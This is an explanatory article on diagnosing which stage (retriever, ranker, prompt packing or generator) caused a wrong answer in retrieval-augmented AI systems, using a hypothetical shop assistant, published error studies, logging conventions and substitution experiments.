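# Assigning blame across retriever, ranker and generator in compound AI systems

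## Why a wrong answer does not show which stage failed

Many AI systems that answer questions first search a collection of documents for relevant passages, then have a language model write an answer from them. Customer-service assistants, legal research tools and search engines that reply in full sentences often work this way. When one of these systems gives a wrong answer, whoever has to fix the error or pay for it needs to know which part failed, but the answer itself seldom shows this.

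### The three stages

Before any questions arrive, the operator splits the documents into short passages, and a model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The *retriever* converts each question into a vector too and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. This is fast even over millions of passages, but the comparison is crude, so the retriever returns a long list. The *ranker*, which many papers call a reranker and some systems omit, compares the question with the text of each passage on that list, reorders the list and passes on only the top few. The *generator* is the language model that receives the question, the selected passages and some standing instructions, and returns the answer.

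In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) configured five open-source systems to give the ranker up to 64 candidates and the generator six passages. Some of these systems also rewrite the user's question before searching, a step that belongs to the retriever in the three-stage division.

A *gold passage* is a passage labelled as containing the information needed to answer the question. *Recall at k* is the share of all gold passages that appear in the first k results. A *grounded* answer is one that the passages given to the generator support, whether or not it is true. A *trace* is the stored record of what each stage received and returned for one question.

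Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever over 21 million Wikipedia passages and a generator, but no ranker. They trained the two together, so each training error adjusted both the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes the question. The gradient determined how much each changed, so nobody had to decide which was to blame.

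Builders now tend to assemble the stages from separate products. The five systems that Naveed and colleagues ran used seven providers. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that such mixed systems cannot be trained jointly in that way, so a person has to decide which stage is to blame.

Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the wider term "compound AI system" to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) credits Zaharia and colleagues (2024) with defining it as several interacting components that together carry out an AI task. In the broad sense, the term covers any system that produces its output by passing data through several components, at least one of them an AI model. *Design Methodology*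 restricts it to systems in which the designer fixes in advance which component handles what and in which order. In an "agentic" system, by contrast, the language model picks the next step as it goes. A fixed order at least limits the number of stages that could have caused a wrong answer.

### One answer, four traces

In a hypothetical shop's assistant, the retriever passes 64 candidates to the ranker, which passes six passages to the generator. A customer asks how long she has to return a sale item. The assistant replies, "You can return sale items within 30 days," but the shop's policy for sale items is 14 days. The document collection holds a general returns page, which gives 30 days for ordinary purchases, and a separate passage of sale terms, which is the gold passage. At least four different traces end in this wrong answer.

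| Case | Retriever returns | Ranker passes on | Generator does | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 64 passages, none of them the sale terms | Six passages, general returns page on top | Repeats the 30 days from the general page | Retriever |
| Cut | 64 passages, sale terms at rank 40 | Six passages, sale terms not among them | Repeats the 30 days from the general page | Ranker |
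| Misread | 64 passages, sale terms at rank 3 | Six passages, sale terms among them | Has both periods in its input and gives the wrong one | Generator |
| Outdated | 64 passages, sale terms at rank 1 | Six passages, sale terms on top | Repeats the 30 days that the sale terms still give | No stage: the shop shortened the period and nobody updated the document |

The generator may receive exactly the same six passages in the missed and cut cases, so saving its whole input as well as its answer would not be enough to tell them apart. That requires the retriever's list, where recall at 64 is 0 in the missed case and 1 in the cut case.

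Assigning blame in the cut case also requires someone to write down what each stage is supposed to do. If the retriever is supposed to put the best passage near the top, it did poorly by ranking that passage 40th. If it only has to get the passage onto the list, it did its job and the ranker failed. A strict reader could also fault the generator in both cases for applying a general page to sale items without any caution.

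One study found errors like those in the missed, cut and misread cases. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort 832 wrong answers from a test system. It attributed 229 to missed retrieval, 53 to the ranker placing needed passages too low, and 178 to misinterpretation by the generator. These counts are rough because the classifier and human annotators named the same stage only 57.8 percent of the time.

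One of Leung and colleagues' examples of a cut passage closely resembles the shop case. A user asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, and the system named the one with four years. The retriever had found the passage giving the other man eight years, but the ranker placed it below the cutoff. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the document collection from their scheme, so it has no category for the case with the outdated document.

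A passage can also go missing before the search. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split the same texts into pieces of different sizes and discarded very short leftovers. Before any search began, 23 of 500 questions had lost their answer with the smallest pieces, compared with three with the largest.

A common shortcut sorts wrong answers by two scores, one for whether the passages contained what the answer needed and one for whether they support the answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes blaming retrieval if the needed content is missing, and generation if the content is present but the answer departs from it. If both scores are fine, a person should check the reference answer. On 600 simulated wrong answers with a planted cause, the rule's verdict matched that cause 91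 percent of the time.

Applied to the shop, though, it groups the missed, cut and outdated cases together, because in none of them did the generator receive a passage that included the 14-day figure. According to the book, retrieval and generation failures are "fixed by different people with different tools". The same is true of the cases within this group. The missed case needs a better search, the cut case needs a better ranker, and the outdated case needs someone to edit a web page.

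The source an assistant cites also tells us little about which stage failed. Researchers use "attribution" both for naming the passage that supports an answer and for naming the stage that caused an error, but a system can easily provide the first without the second. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) put 3,000 questions to each of several commercial systems. Excluding questions planted to have no answer in the knowledge base, 98 percent of one product's wrong answers cited sources, and all of another's came with retrieved passages attached. In the shop, the answer would come with a plausible link to the general returns page in both the missed and the cut case, and a reader could not tell from the link which passage had failed to reach the generator. A citation does help in the outdated case, since a reader can open the page and notice its date.

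### How a fault passes down the pipeline or disappears

A faulty stage spoils the input to later stages, so the answer can be wrong even when those stages work correctly. Naveed and colleagues tested this by tampering with one stage of a running system and letting the other stages run. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade each stage, then checked whether the tampering had produced a real fault. The judges confirmed in 50 runs that the retriever's output lacked the evidence. Of those runs, 49 ended in a wrong answer, but the judges faulted a later stage in only eight. Of the 29 runs with a confirmed ranker fault, 26 ended in a wrong answer.

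Faults in the search query had quite different effects. When the researchers misspelled the key name in the retriever's query, only three of 74 runs went wrong, presumably because a search by meaning tolerates a typo.

A fault can fail to reach the answer in two ways. A later stage may repair it. If the shop's ranker had moved the sale terms from rank 40 to rank 2, the retriever's poor placing would not have harmed the answer. *IRB* (2026) found that reordering the retrieved passages consistently made answers more correct. The generator may instead hide the fault by answering correctly from what it learned in training, even though the passages lack the answer.

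In an example from Naveed and colleagues, an employee asks a chatbot what GDPR stands for. The retriever fails to find the definition, but the chatbot answers correctly anyway. The retriever is still faulty, and the fault will show when someone asks about the company's own procedures, which no model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, the original RAG system also correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

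How often a current generator hides a retrieval fault is hard to pin down, and the evidence pulls in different directions:

- Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, looked at questions that GPT-5 Mini could answer unaided but for which the search had missed needed passages. The model still got about half of them right in finance, law and patents, but only 9.6 percent on general Wikipedia questions, where it mostly declined to answer.
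- The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) had instructions to answer only from the passages. Given true but off-topic ones, it declined in all 147 runs, though it could answer many of the questions with no passages at all.
- *IRB* reports that models which have the right answer from training tend to prefer it to wrong passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found retrieved text overriding answers that the models had got right on their own.

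The operator's instructions and the type of question probably each explain part of this spread. A strict instruction makes retrieval faults easier to diagnose, because they then lead to a refusal rather than a lucky answer.

Wrong answers undercount faulty stages because some faults are hidden or repaired. In 1,500 runs without tampering, Naveed and colleagues found at least one faulty stage in 551, and 202 of those runs still produced a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 252 had a faulty stage before the generator. The paper sometimes describes these 252 as errors that the earlier stage *caused*, which is a stronger claim, because the generator may have failed independently in the same run. Eight wrong answers had no faulty stage, as in the shop's outdated case, though a mistaken label could produce the same result. LLM judges assigned all these labels, and no person checked them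 on the test runs.

### One error or many

"Which stage is to blame?" can mean two things. The customer who came back on day 20 and got no refund wants to know what caused her wrong answer, while the engineer with a month to make improvements wants to know which stage is weakest over many errors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant takes 100 questions. The retriever and ranker together deliver the gold passage for 80 of them, and the generator reads it correctly 90% of the time, which gives 72 right answers. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses the same calculation, multiplying the chance that retrieval succeeds by the chance that generation then succeeds, and treats the model's own knowledge as a separate route to a right answer. If that route gives the right answer to five of the 20 questions where the search failed, the assistant gets 77 right and 23 wrong. Of those errors,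 15 come from the search and eight from the generator.

The engineer should probably start with the search, because 65 percent of errors start there. But the customer's error may be one of the eight that start elsewhere, and if the trace shows the sale terms in the generator's input, the 65 percent figure is no evidence about her case. Conversely, one embarrassing misreading is a poor reason to replace the generator. An engineer who studies only wrong answers will also count 15 search failures instead of 20, because the other five still led to right answers.

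Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs. One component listed the objects in a photograph, another wrote candidate captions from the list, and a third ranked the captions. People corrected each component's output by hand to see how the final captions would change. Across 1,000 images, correcting the ranker's output raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 73.6 percent, while correcting the object list raised it only to 68.0 percent. The designers had expected the object list to matter more.

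The effect on an individual image could be the opposite of the average. In one case, correcting the word list removed a computer but made the caption worse, because the next component treated a teddy bear in glasses as implausible and generated a caption about a person instead.

A stage's own score also doesn't reliably show whether the whole system has improved. When Muthyam raised the number of retrieved passages from two to five, the share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 72.6 to 83.4 percent, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 45.5 to 36.7 percent. The generator was a small, older model with a tight limit on input length, so a current model might not show the same drop.

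Three rules for assigning blame recur in this literature. Under the *earliest-fault rule*, which Leung and colleagues gave their annotators, the first stage in the pipeline that did its job wrongly is to blame. Under the *but-for test*, a stage is to blame if the answer would have been right had that stage worked properly. The third rule divides a total, such as the accuracy lost over many questions, among the stages by how much each contributes. These rules can disagree about a single trace. If the shop's retriever missed the sale terms, and the generator would have misread them anyway, the retriever is to blame under the earliest-fault rule, but no stage is to blame under the but-for test applied to one stage at a time.

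## Recording each stage and following the needed passage through the log

The earliest-fault rule takes the least work of the three to apply because nobody has to run the system again. An engineer takes the trace of a wrong answer, looks up the gold passage for that question and finds the first stage where the passage is missing. This works only if the trace covers every stage and the gold label is right, and the engineer can't safely assume either.

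### What to store

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common names and formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers searches as well as calls to language models. Greptime (2026) lists searches as an addition in version 1.40. The table compares what these conventions specify with what an engineer needs to assign blame. An "opt-in" field stays empty unless the operator switches it on.

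| What to store | Why it matters for blame | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| The query the retriever received, after any rewriting | Rewriting may have dropped the word "sale" | Opt-in |
| Identifier and score of each passage the retriever returned | Tells the missed case from the cut case | Opt-in |
| Identifier and score of each passage the ranker passed on | Tells the cut case from the misread case | No operation for ranking |
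| The exact prompt, with instructions and passages | Shows what the generator had to work with | Opt-in, and the software may shorten it |
| Name and version of each model | A provider may have changed the model since | Separate fields for the generator model requested and the one that replied |
| Version of the document index | The documents may have changed since | An identifier for the data source, but no version |
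| Sampling settings, such as temperature and seed | The answer may have depended on chance | Recommended, with the seed only if the request sets one |

With the default settings, the trace records that a search took place and how long it took, but not the query or the passages. These are left out for good reason, since customers type names and order numbers into their questions, and OpenTelemetry warns that queries and prompts may contain sensitive information. An operator who wants to assign blame has to switch these fields on before anything goes wrong, and decide who may read them and for how long.

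The missing ranking operation is a more awkward gap, because most of the procedure below depends on comparing the lists before and after ranking. OpenInference, a set of conventions documented by the monitoring company Arize, covers this stage. It has fields for the ranker's query, its model, the number of passages it should keep, and the full lists of passages going in and coming out. An operator who uses only OpenTelemetry's fields would have to add similar ones.

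OpenTelemetry's conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by August 21. Two systems that follow the conventions may therefore store different fields.

Passage identifiers aren't enough if the documents can change. Suppose the shop corrects its sale terms from 30 days to 14 after the customer complains. An engineer who later looks up the old identifier finds a passage that gives 14 days, assumes the prompt contained that text, and blames the generator for answering 30, when the fault was in the outdated document. Storing the text of each passage, or a version number that leads back to it, avoids this mistake.

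The ranker's list may also differ from what the generator reads, because ordinary code packs the passages into the prompt and drops or cuts some of them if they exceed a length limit. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, measured the effect with a very tight limit of 160 tokens, or a little over 100 words. In 7,739 runs, the search put every gold passage among its top five results, but the answer was missing from the packed prompt in 27 percent of those runs. The generator's output exactly matched the reference answer in 11 percent of the runs where the answer was missing and 50 percent of the runs where it was still in the prompt.

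Some of that 27 percent are paraphrased answers that Bala's word-for-word check missed, and a longer prompt would presumably lose fewer answers. But an engineer who had stored only the retrieved passages would have blamed the generator for all of these losses.

Sampling settings matter because most generators pick each word partly at random. The same prompt can produce "14 days" on one run and "30 days" on the next, and the trace holds only one. According to OpenTelemetry, reusing a stored seed makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a generator gets the sale terms wrong once in 20 runs, it is still at fault for the answer the customer received, but an engineer who reruns the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong.

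### Deciding that an answer is wrong

Sorting starts only after an answer is judged wrong. Leung and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the system's answer with the question and a reference answer, then label it correct, possibly correct, incorrect or abstained. On DragonBall, a benchmark with 3,108 English questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine, GPT-4o marked 27 percent of the answers incorrect. These are the 832 errors mentioned earlier.

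People then reviewed 406 of those errors and confirmed 377, so about one in 14 was not an error. They reviewed only answers that GPT-4o had rejected, so the check doesn't measure how many wrong answers it accepted.

Stricter scoring can count correct answers as errors. In *TASR-RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored their system by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as the reference. Inspecting errors by hand, they attributed 33 percent of the generator's errors to a failure to produce the exact answer string, often because of an abbreviation or a date format. Some of those answers were probably right in substance, in which case no stage had failed.

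The reference answer may also be wrong. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined answers that a model had marked incorrect even though the passages seemed to contain everything necessary. In some of these cases, the reference answer contradicted the source. In the shop, if the test set still gave 30 days for sale items, a correct answer of 14 days would be marked wrong. Because the gold passage would be in the prompt, the generator would be blamed even though it had read the passage correctly.

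The evaluation also needs a rule for refusals. If the retriever misses the sale terms and the assistant replies that it doesn't know, the customer has no answer, but the generator has done what it should. Counting this refusal as a wrong answer makes sense as long as the blame goes to the retriever.

### How incomplete labels shift the blame

Benchmarks rarely label every passage that could answer a question. For DragonBall, Leung and colleagues knew only which documents held each answer. They showed GPT-4o-mini all the passages from those documents, asked it ten times which were necessary, and kept those it chose more than eight times. Any passage in another document that contained the same fact went unlabeled.

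Suppose the shop also has a page of common questions that correctly gives 14 days for sale items, but nobody has labelled it as gold. The retriever finds this page but misses the sale terms, the ranker passes the page on, and the generator misreads it. The retriever gets the blame because the labelled passage isn't on its list, even though the page it found had the right figure.

Missing labels therefore shift blame from the generator to the search. Labelling too generously can make the ranker look at fault. If the sale terms appear on two pages and both count as gold, a ranker that sensibly drops the duplicate seems to have lost a passage the generator needed. The simplest safeguard is for someone to read a sample of the prompts behind the errors blamed on the search and check whether they contained the answer.

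### Sorting the errors of a 1,000-question pipeline

For each wrong answer, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Check that the reference answer is right and that some document contains it. If either check fails, no stage is to blame.
2. Look for the gold passage on the retriever's list. If it isn't there, blame the retriever, and read the stored query to see whether the rewriting caused the miss.
3. Look for it in the ranker's output. If it isn't there, blame the ranker.
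4. Look for it in the exact prompt. If it isn't there, blame the code that packed the prompt.
5. If the passage is in the prompt, blame the generator.

When a question needs several passages, a stage fails its check as soon as it loses one of them.

Suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 questions, each with one gold passage and a correct reference answer, and its packing code never drops anything. The retriever finds the gold passage for 800 questions, and the ranker keeps it for 640. The generator answers 80 percent of those 640 correctly. For the other 360, it has to guess or rely on its training, and it answers 10 percent correctly.

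| How far the gold passage got | Questions | Right | Wrong | Stage to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the retriever's list | 200 | 20 | 180 | Retriever |
| On the retriever's list, but not in the ranker's output | 160 | 16 | 144 | Ranker |
| In the prompt | 640 | 512 | 128 | Generator |
| Total | 1,000 | 548 | 452 | |

The retriever gets 40 percent of the blame, the ranker 32 percent and the generator 28 percent, but all three are equally reliable. The retriever fails on 200 of 1,000 questions, the ranker on 160 of the 800 where it receives a gold passage, and the generator on 128 of the 640 where it receives one, so each has a failure rate of 20 percent. The retriever gets more blame only because it comes first and so has more chances to fail.

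The counts show where most errors begin, while the rates are a fairer way to compare the products the shop bought from three suppliers. Neither measures how many answers a better retriever would correct, because the ranker would still have to select the newly found passage and the generator would still have to use it properly.

Missing labels can also change the order in which components are blamed. Suppose that for 20 of the 180 errors blamed on the retriever, the prompt contained an unlabelled passage with the right answer. Correcting those labels moves the 20 errors to the generator, giving counts of 160 for the retriever, 144 for the ranker and 148 for the generator. The generator now has more errors than the ranker, although only 20 of the 452 verdicts changed.

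The choice of which errors to inspect can matter even more. Sun and colleagues inspected only errors for which the search had found the necessary evidence. They attributed 64.5 percent of these to the steps after ranking and concluded that reasoning was the main bottleneck. That may be true of the errors they inspected, but because they excluded search failures, their result doesn't show how often the search failed. Excluding the retriever's 180 errors from the invented pipeline raises the generator's share of errors from 28 to 47 percent, even though its performance hasn't changed.

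With one gold passage, an engineer reaches the same verdict working forwards from the retriever or backwards from the prompt, because a passage in the prompt must have come through both earlier stages. With several gold passages, the two directions can give different verdicts, because the retriever may lose one passage while the generator misreads another. The verdict then depends on how much evidence the generator must have, under a given rule, before it can be blamed.

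### RAGEC, an automated version

Leung and colleagues used a classifier called RAGEC ("RAG Error Classification") to automate this kind of sorting. It adds another possible source of error, "chunking", which is the splitting of documents into passages. It then assigns a type of error within each stage, from a list of 16. The table shows how many times it chose each type for the 832 DragonBall errors.

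| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Passages are too short to make sense alone | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Passages are too long and mix several topics | 32 |
| | Context mismatch | A split separates a fact from the name or definition it depends on | 207 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | Needed passages are not on the list | 229 |
| | Low relevance | Results have only a loose connection to the question | 33 |
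| | Semantic drift | Results share the question's keywords but not its meaning | 0 |
| Ranking | Low recall | A needed passage ends up below the cutoff | 53 |
| | Low precision | Irrelevant passages rank high and confuse the generator | 6 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The generator answers when it should decline | 6 |
| | Fabricated content | It makes up something that no passage supports | 34 |
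| | Parametric overreliance | It uses what it learned in training instead of the passages | 4 |
| | Incomplete answer | It leaves out important details | 17 |
| | Misinterpretation | It misreads or misstates a passage | 178 |
| | Contextual misalignment | It gives true facts that don't answer the question | 14 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | It gets the order of events wrong | 3 |
| | Numerical error | It miscalculates or misstates a figure | 16 |

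The low total of 59 ranking errors is weak evidence about rankers in general. In this system the retriever returned only eight passages and the ranker kept five, so it could drop at most three. A ranker that has to choose six passages from 64, as in the shop, has far more opportunity to drop the needed one.

RAGEC finds the stage by working backwards from the generator:

1. If more than half of the gold passages reached the generator, it blames the generator. It also does so if it has found no gold passages at all, on the assumption that the question has no answer and the generator should have declined.
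2. Otherwise, if the ranker dropped any gold passage that the retriever had found, it blames the ranker.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini lists the main concepts in the question and checks which of them appear in the gold passages. If fewer than 80 percent do, RAGEC blames chunking.
4. If none of this applies, it blames the retriever.

One of Leung and colleagues' examples illustrates the check for chunking. A user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer refers only to "the country", because the name is in an earlier passage. The retriever therefore ranks the passage too low, and the blame goes to the chunking step for separating it from the name.

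RAGEC uses a more-than-half threshold because several gold passages may repeat the same fact, so the generator doesn't always need all of them. But the share that arrives doesn't show whether the passages are duplicates or each hold a different part of the answer. If a question needs three facts from three passages and only two arrive, RAGEC blames the generator even though it couldn't have completed the answer. If two passages both give the 14 days and the ranker drops one, RAGEC blames the ranker because exactly half arrived, even though the generator had everything it needed.

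Leung and colleagues tested the tool by comparing its results with their own labels for the 377 confirmed errors. They labelled the errors themselves because the task required understanding each stage.

| Annotators blamed | RAGEC blamed chunking | RAGEC blamed retrieval | RAGEC blamed ranking | RAGEC blamed generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
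| Ranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The two agree on 218 errors, which is the 57.8 percent given earlier. Blaming retrieval for every error, without reading any traces, would have matched the annotators on 42.7 percent. Some of the disagreement is between chunking and retrieval, which are hard to tell apart. Treating them as a single stage raises agreement to 67.6 percent, which is still low for deciding who is responsible for a particular error.

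RAGEC assigns 122 cases to the generator and 127 to retrieval, while the annotators assigned 93 to the generator and 161 to retrieval. The annotators agreed with only 62 of RAGEC's 122 generator cases and found an earlier fault in the other 60, usually in retrieval.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in rules. The annotators followed the earliest-fault rule, whereas RAGEC blames the generator if more than half of the gold passages reach it. If the retriever finds two of three gold passages and the generator misreads one of them, the annotators would blame the retriever and RAGEC would blame the generator. This is an inference from the two procedures, and the table doesn't show how many of the 40 cases in which RAGEC blamed generation and the annotators blamed retrieval fit this pattern.

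The difference in rules can't explain the 31 cases where the annotators blamed the generator but RAGEC assigned the error to an earlier stage. Faulty gold labels seem a more likely cause, since an unlabelled or duplicate passage would produce this pattern.

The totals for ranking show another limit. RAGEC attributed 45 errors to the ranker and the annotators attributed 46, but only 22 errors are in both groups. Totals can match because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Leung and colleagues used RAGEC's totals to choose repairs, but the totals don't show whether RAGEC attributed a particular error to the right stage.

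RAGEC's choice among the 16 types is less reliable still, matching the annotators' choice in 40.3 percent of cases. GPT-4o-mini chooses ten times per error, and RAGEC uses the most frequent answer. All ten answers were the same for 388 of the 832 errors (about 47 percent), so a model's consistency is not a good reason to trust its verdict. The researchers also tried presenting the traces to a language model in several other ways, but the results all matched the annotators' choices less often.

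### Testing whether the passages were enough

Real customers' questions come without gold labels, so an engineer can instead check whether the passages in the trace contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call this "sufficient context". They define passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, and insufficient if information is missing, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence saying that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient.

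The engineer can find the stage at fault by applying the test to the retriever's list, the ranker's output and the prompt. If the retriever's list is sufficient but the ranker's output is not, the ranker lost something needed. If the retriever's list is insufficient, either the retriever missed the passage or the collection never had it, and someone has to search the documents to find out which.

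A plausible answer can be false. In the shop example with the outdated document, the passages are sufficient and the answer is grounded in them, but it is wrong. So when the passages pass the test, the engineer still has to check whether they support the wrong answer and, if they do, whether the document itself is wrong.

The missed and cut cases are a harder test than they seem, because a hasty reader might accept the 30 days on the general returns page as a plausible answer to a question about sale items, as the generator did. A careful reader would call the page insufficient.

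Language models can do the judging fairly well. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels on 93 percent of the pairs when its instructions included a worked example and 87 percent without one. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the passages scored 81 percent, which is respectable for a method that takes almost no computation. With only 115 pairs, however, the true figure for the 93 percent result could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent.

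The test can also reveal problems with gold labels. Each question in the MuSiQue benchmark requires several facts and comes with a fixed set of passages. Gemini classified those passages as insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. It may have done so wrongly in some cases, but if even a good part of those classifications are right, a procedure that only checks whether the labelled passages reached the generator will often blame the generator when the passages lacked the information needed to answer.

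The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested were right 35 to 62 percent of the time even without sufficient context. They could answer many of the questions from training. Other questions had only two possible answers, or came with passages that filled a gap in what the model already knew. Checking for sufficient context therefore predicts errors poorly, though it can still help to sort them afterward.

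Some researchers define sufficiency by what a particular generator can do. *TRIO* (2026) describes a system that runs its generator 16 times on the same passages, labels them sufficient if all 16 answers are right and insufficient if all 16 are wrong, and trains a judge on these labels. This definition makes sense for deciding when to stop searching, but it is circular for assigning blame. If the generator misread the sale terms every time, the passages would be labeled insufficient and the search would be blamed for the generator's mistake.

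Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, argue that sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them. They support this with questions about made-up news events, which no model could have learned about in training. On these questions, four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer did barely better than chance, while the paper's own method, which doesn't use a generated answer, did much better.

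Another experiment tested whether a generator can detect that the documents lack the answer. Twelve open models were told to reply "unanswerable" in that case. On 300 questions with insufficient passages, the models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the time. They also refused to answer up to 29.7 percent of questions for which the passages were sufficient.

The model in *In RAG We Trust?* always declined to answer, but its passages were off-topic. Many passages in this test named the right people and places and lacked only the deciding fact. The models in this test were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. Still, an engineer can't reliably tell whether the search worked from whether the model answered confidently or refused.

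Chen and colleagues' method, RINSE, gives a set of passages three scores. One measures how well the passages cover each part of the question, another whether any passage offers an answer, and the third whether a small language model considers the passages sufficient when it reads them together. RINSE then adds them up:

s(q, E) = Σ [h(q, E) − c(|E|) − μ] / σ

Here q is the question, E is the set of passages and h is one of the three raw scores. The term c(|E|) corrects for the number of passages, because a longer list tends to score differently whatever it contains. Subtracting the average μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts the three scores on the same scale, so each counts equally.

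The test of RINSE compared sufficient and insufficient sets of passages built from the same examples. One example is the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born. The sufficient set includes the director's name and year of birth. In the insufficient set, a passage about an award the film won replaces the one with the year. Across six datasets, RINSE gave the sufficient set the higher score 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for a frontier model and 50 percent for chance. Its lowest result on any dataset was 68.4 percent.

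These figures are not directly comparable with Gemini's 93 percent, because picking the better of two sets is a different task from deciding whether a single set is good enough. An engineer with one trace faces the second task, and would need a cutoff score chosen using labelled examples from the same system.

Chen and colleagues also show that a test of this kind can easily look better than it is. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 percent of the time. When people had written unanswerable questions specifically about the passage, the same method worked only 57.3 percent of the time. Wrong answers in practice often resemble the second case, because a retriever nearly always returns passages on the right topic, such as the shop's general returns page, which shares almost every word with the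 customer's question.

A judge can also err more often in one direction than the other. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses a sufficiency judge to decide whether to keep searching. The judge called 6.44 percent of insufficient sets sufficient, but it called 31.60 percent of sufficient sets insufficient. In that system, the second kind of error only triggers an extra search, but in assigning blame it shifts a generator error to the search stages. If the same error rates applied to the 452 errors in the invented pipeline, the judge would wrongly assign about 40 of the generator's 128 errors to the retriever and ranker, and only about 21 of their 324 to the generator. The generator would end up with 109 errors instead of 128.

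## Replacing one stage and running the rest again

An engineer can trace a passage through the log to find where it was lost, but the but-for test depends on whether the answer would have been right if the passage had reached the generator. To find out, she makes a *substitution*, which means replacing one stage's output with a better one and running the later stages again.

In the case where the shop's ranker cut the sale terms, she would put them back into the prompt and see whether the generator now answers 14 days. If it does, the ranker is at fault under the but-for test. If it still answers 30, a better ranker would not have helped this customer. Because the generator's output is partly random, she should run both the original and the changed prompt several times. Making the same kind of change for every question in a test set shows how many more answers the system would get right if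 that stage worked perfectly.

### What to replace

| Substitution | What still runs | What the change in accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gold passages to the retriever's list | Ranker and generator | The cost of the retriever's misses |
| Put the retriever's list in perfect order | Generator | The cost of the ranker's mistakes |
| Put the gold passages straight into the prompt | Generator | The cost of the whole search |
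| Give the same prompt to a stronger model | Nothing else | What a better generator would gain |
| Leave out all passages | Generator | What the search contributes beyond training and guesswork |

Many published experiments put the gold passages straight into the prompt. The shop's system might then answer correctly both in cases where the retriever missed the passage and in cases where the ranker cut it, so the shop couldn't use the result to decide which of the two to replace. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to add the gold passage to the retriever's list and check whether the ranker keeps it.

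A perfect ordering can only use what the retriever found. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for searching images as well as text, computes this ordering by moving the relevant items among the top 30 results ahead of the irrelevant ones, leaving relevant items below rank 30 where they are. Other experiments guarantee that the right item is on the list. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) accepts this guarantee as a fair way to compare rankers, but argues that it can't predict how well a ranker will do in use, where the right item may be missing.

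*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several substitutions on the same 1,452 questions about PDF documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7 percent with a retriever's top three pages. GPT-5.5 scored 71.3 percent with pages from the same retriever, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5 percent with the gold pages. A builder who started with Gemini could therefore have gained 18.8 points by perfecting the search or 19.6 by changing the generator, so the totals give little reason to blame the retriever more than the generator.

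Part of GPT-5.5's advantage may not come from reading the pages. Without any pages, it scored 20.0 percent and Gemini scored 11.6 percent, presumably from guessing and from what each had learned in training.

### Single-stage gains in the 1,000-question pipeline

The invented pipeline answers 548 of its 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose the shop could make one stage perfect and leave the other two unchanged. A perfect retriever always finds the gold passage, a perfect ranker always keeps it if the retriever found it, and a perfect generator answers correctly whenever the gold passage is in the prompt.

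| Stage made perfect | Gold passage in the prompt | Right with it | Right without it | Total right | Gain | Errors under the earliest-fault rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 512 | 36 | 548 | | |
| Retriever | 800 | 640 | 20 | 660 | +112 | 180 |
| Ranker | 800 | 640 | 20 | 660 | +112 | 144 |
| Generator | 640 | 640 | 36 | 676 | +128 | 128 |

By earliest-fault count, the retriever ranks first and the generator last, but repairing the generator gives the largest gain. The retriever misses 200 gold passages. If it found them all, the ranker would still drop 40 and the generator would misread 32 of the remaining 160. The system would get 132 of those 200 questions right, up from 20, a gain of 112. Repairing the generator would correct all 128 of its errors, because no later stage can introduce new ones.

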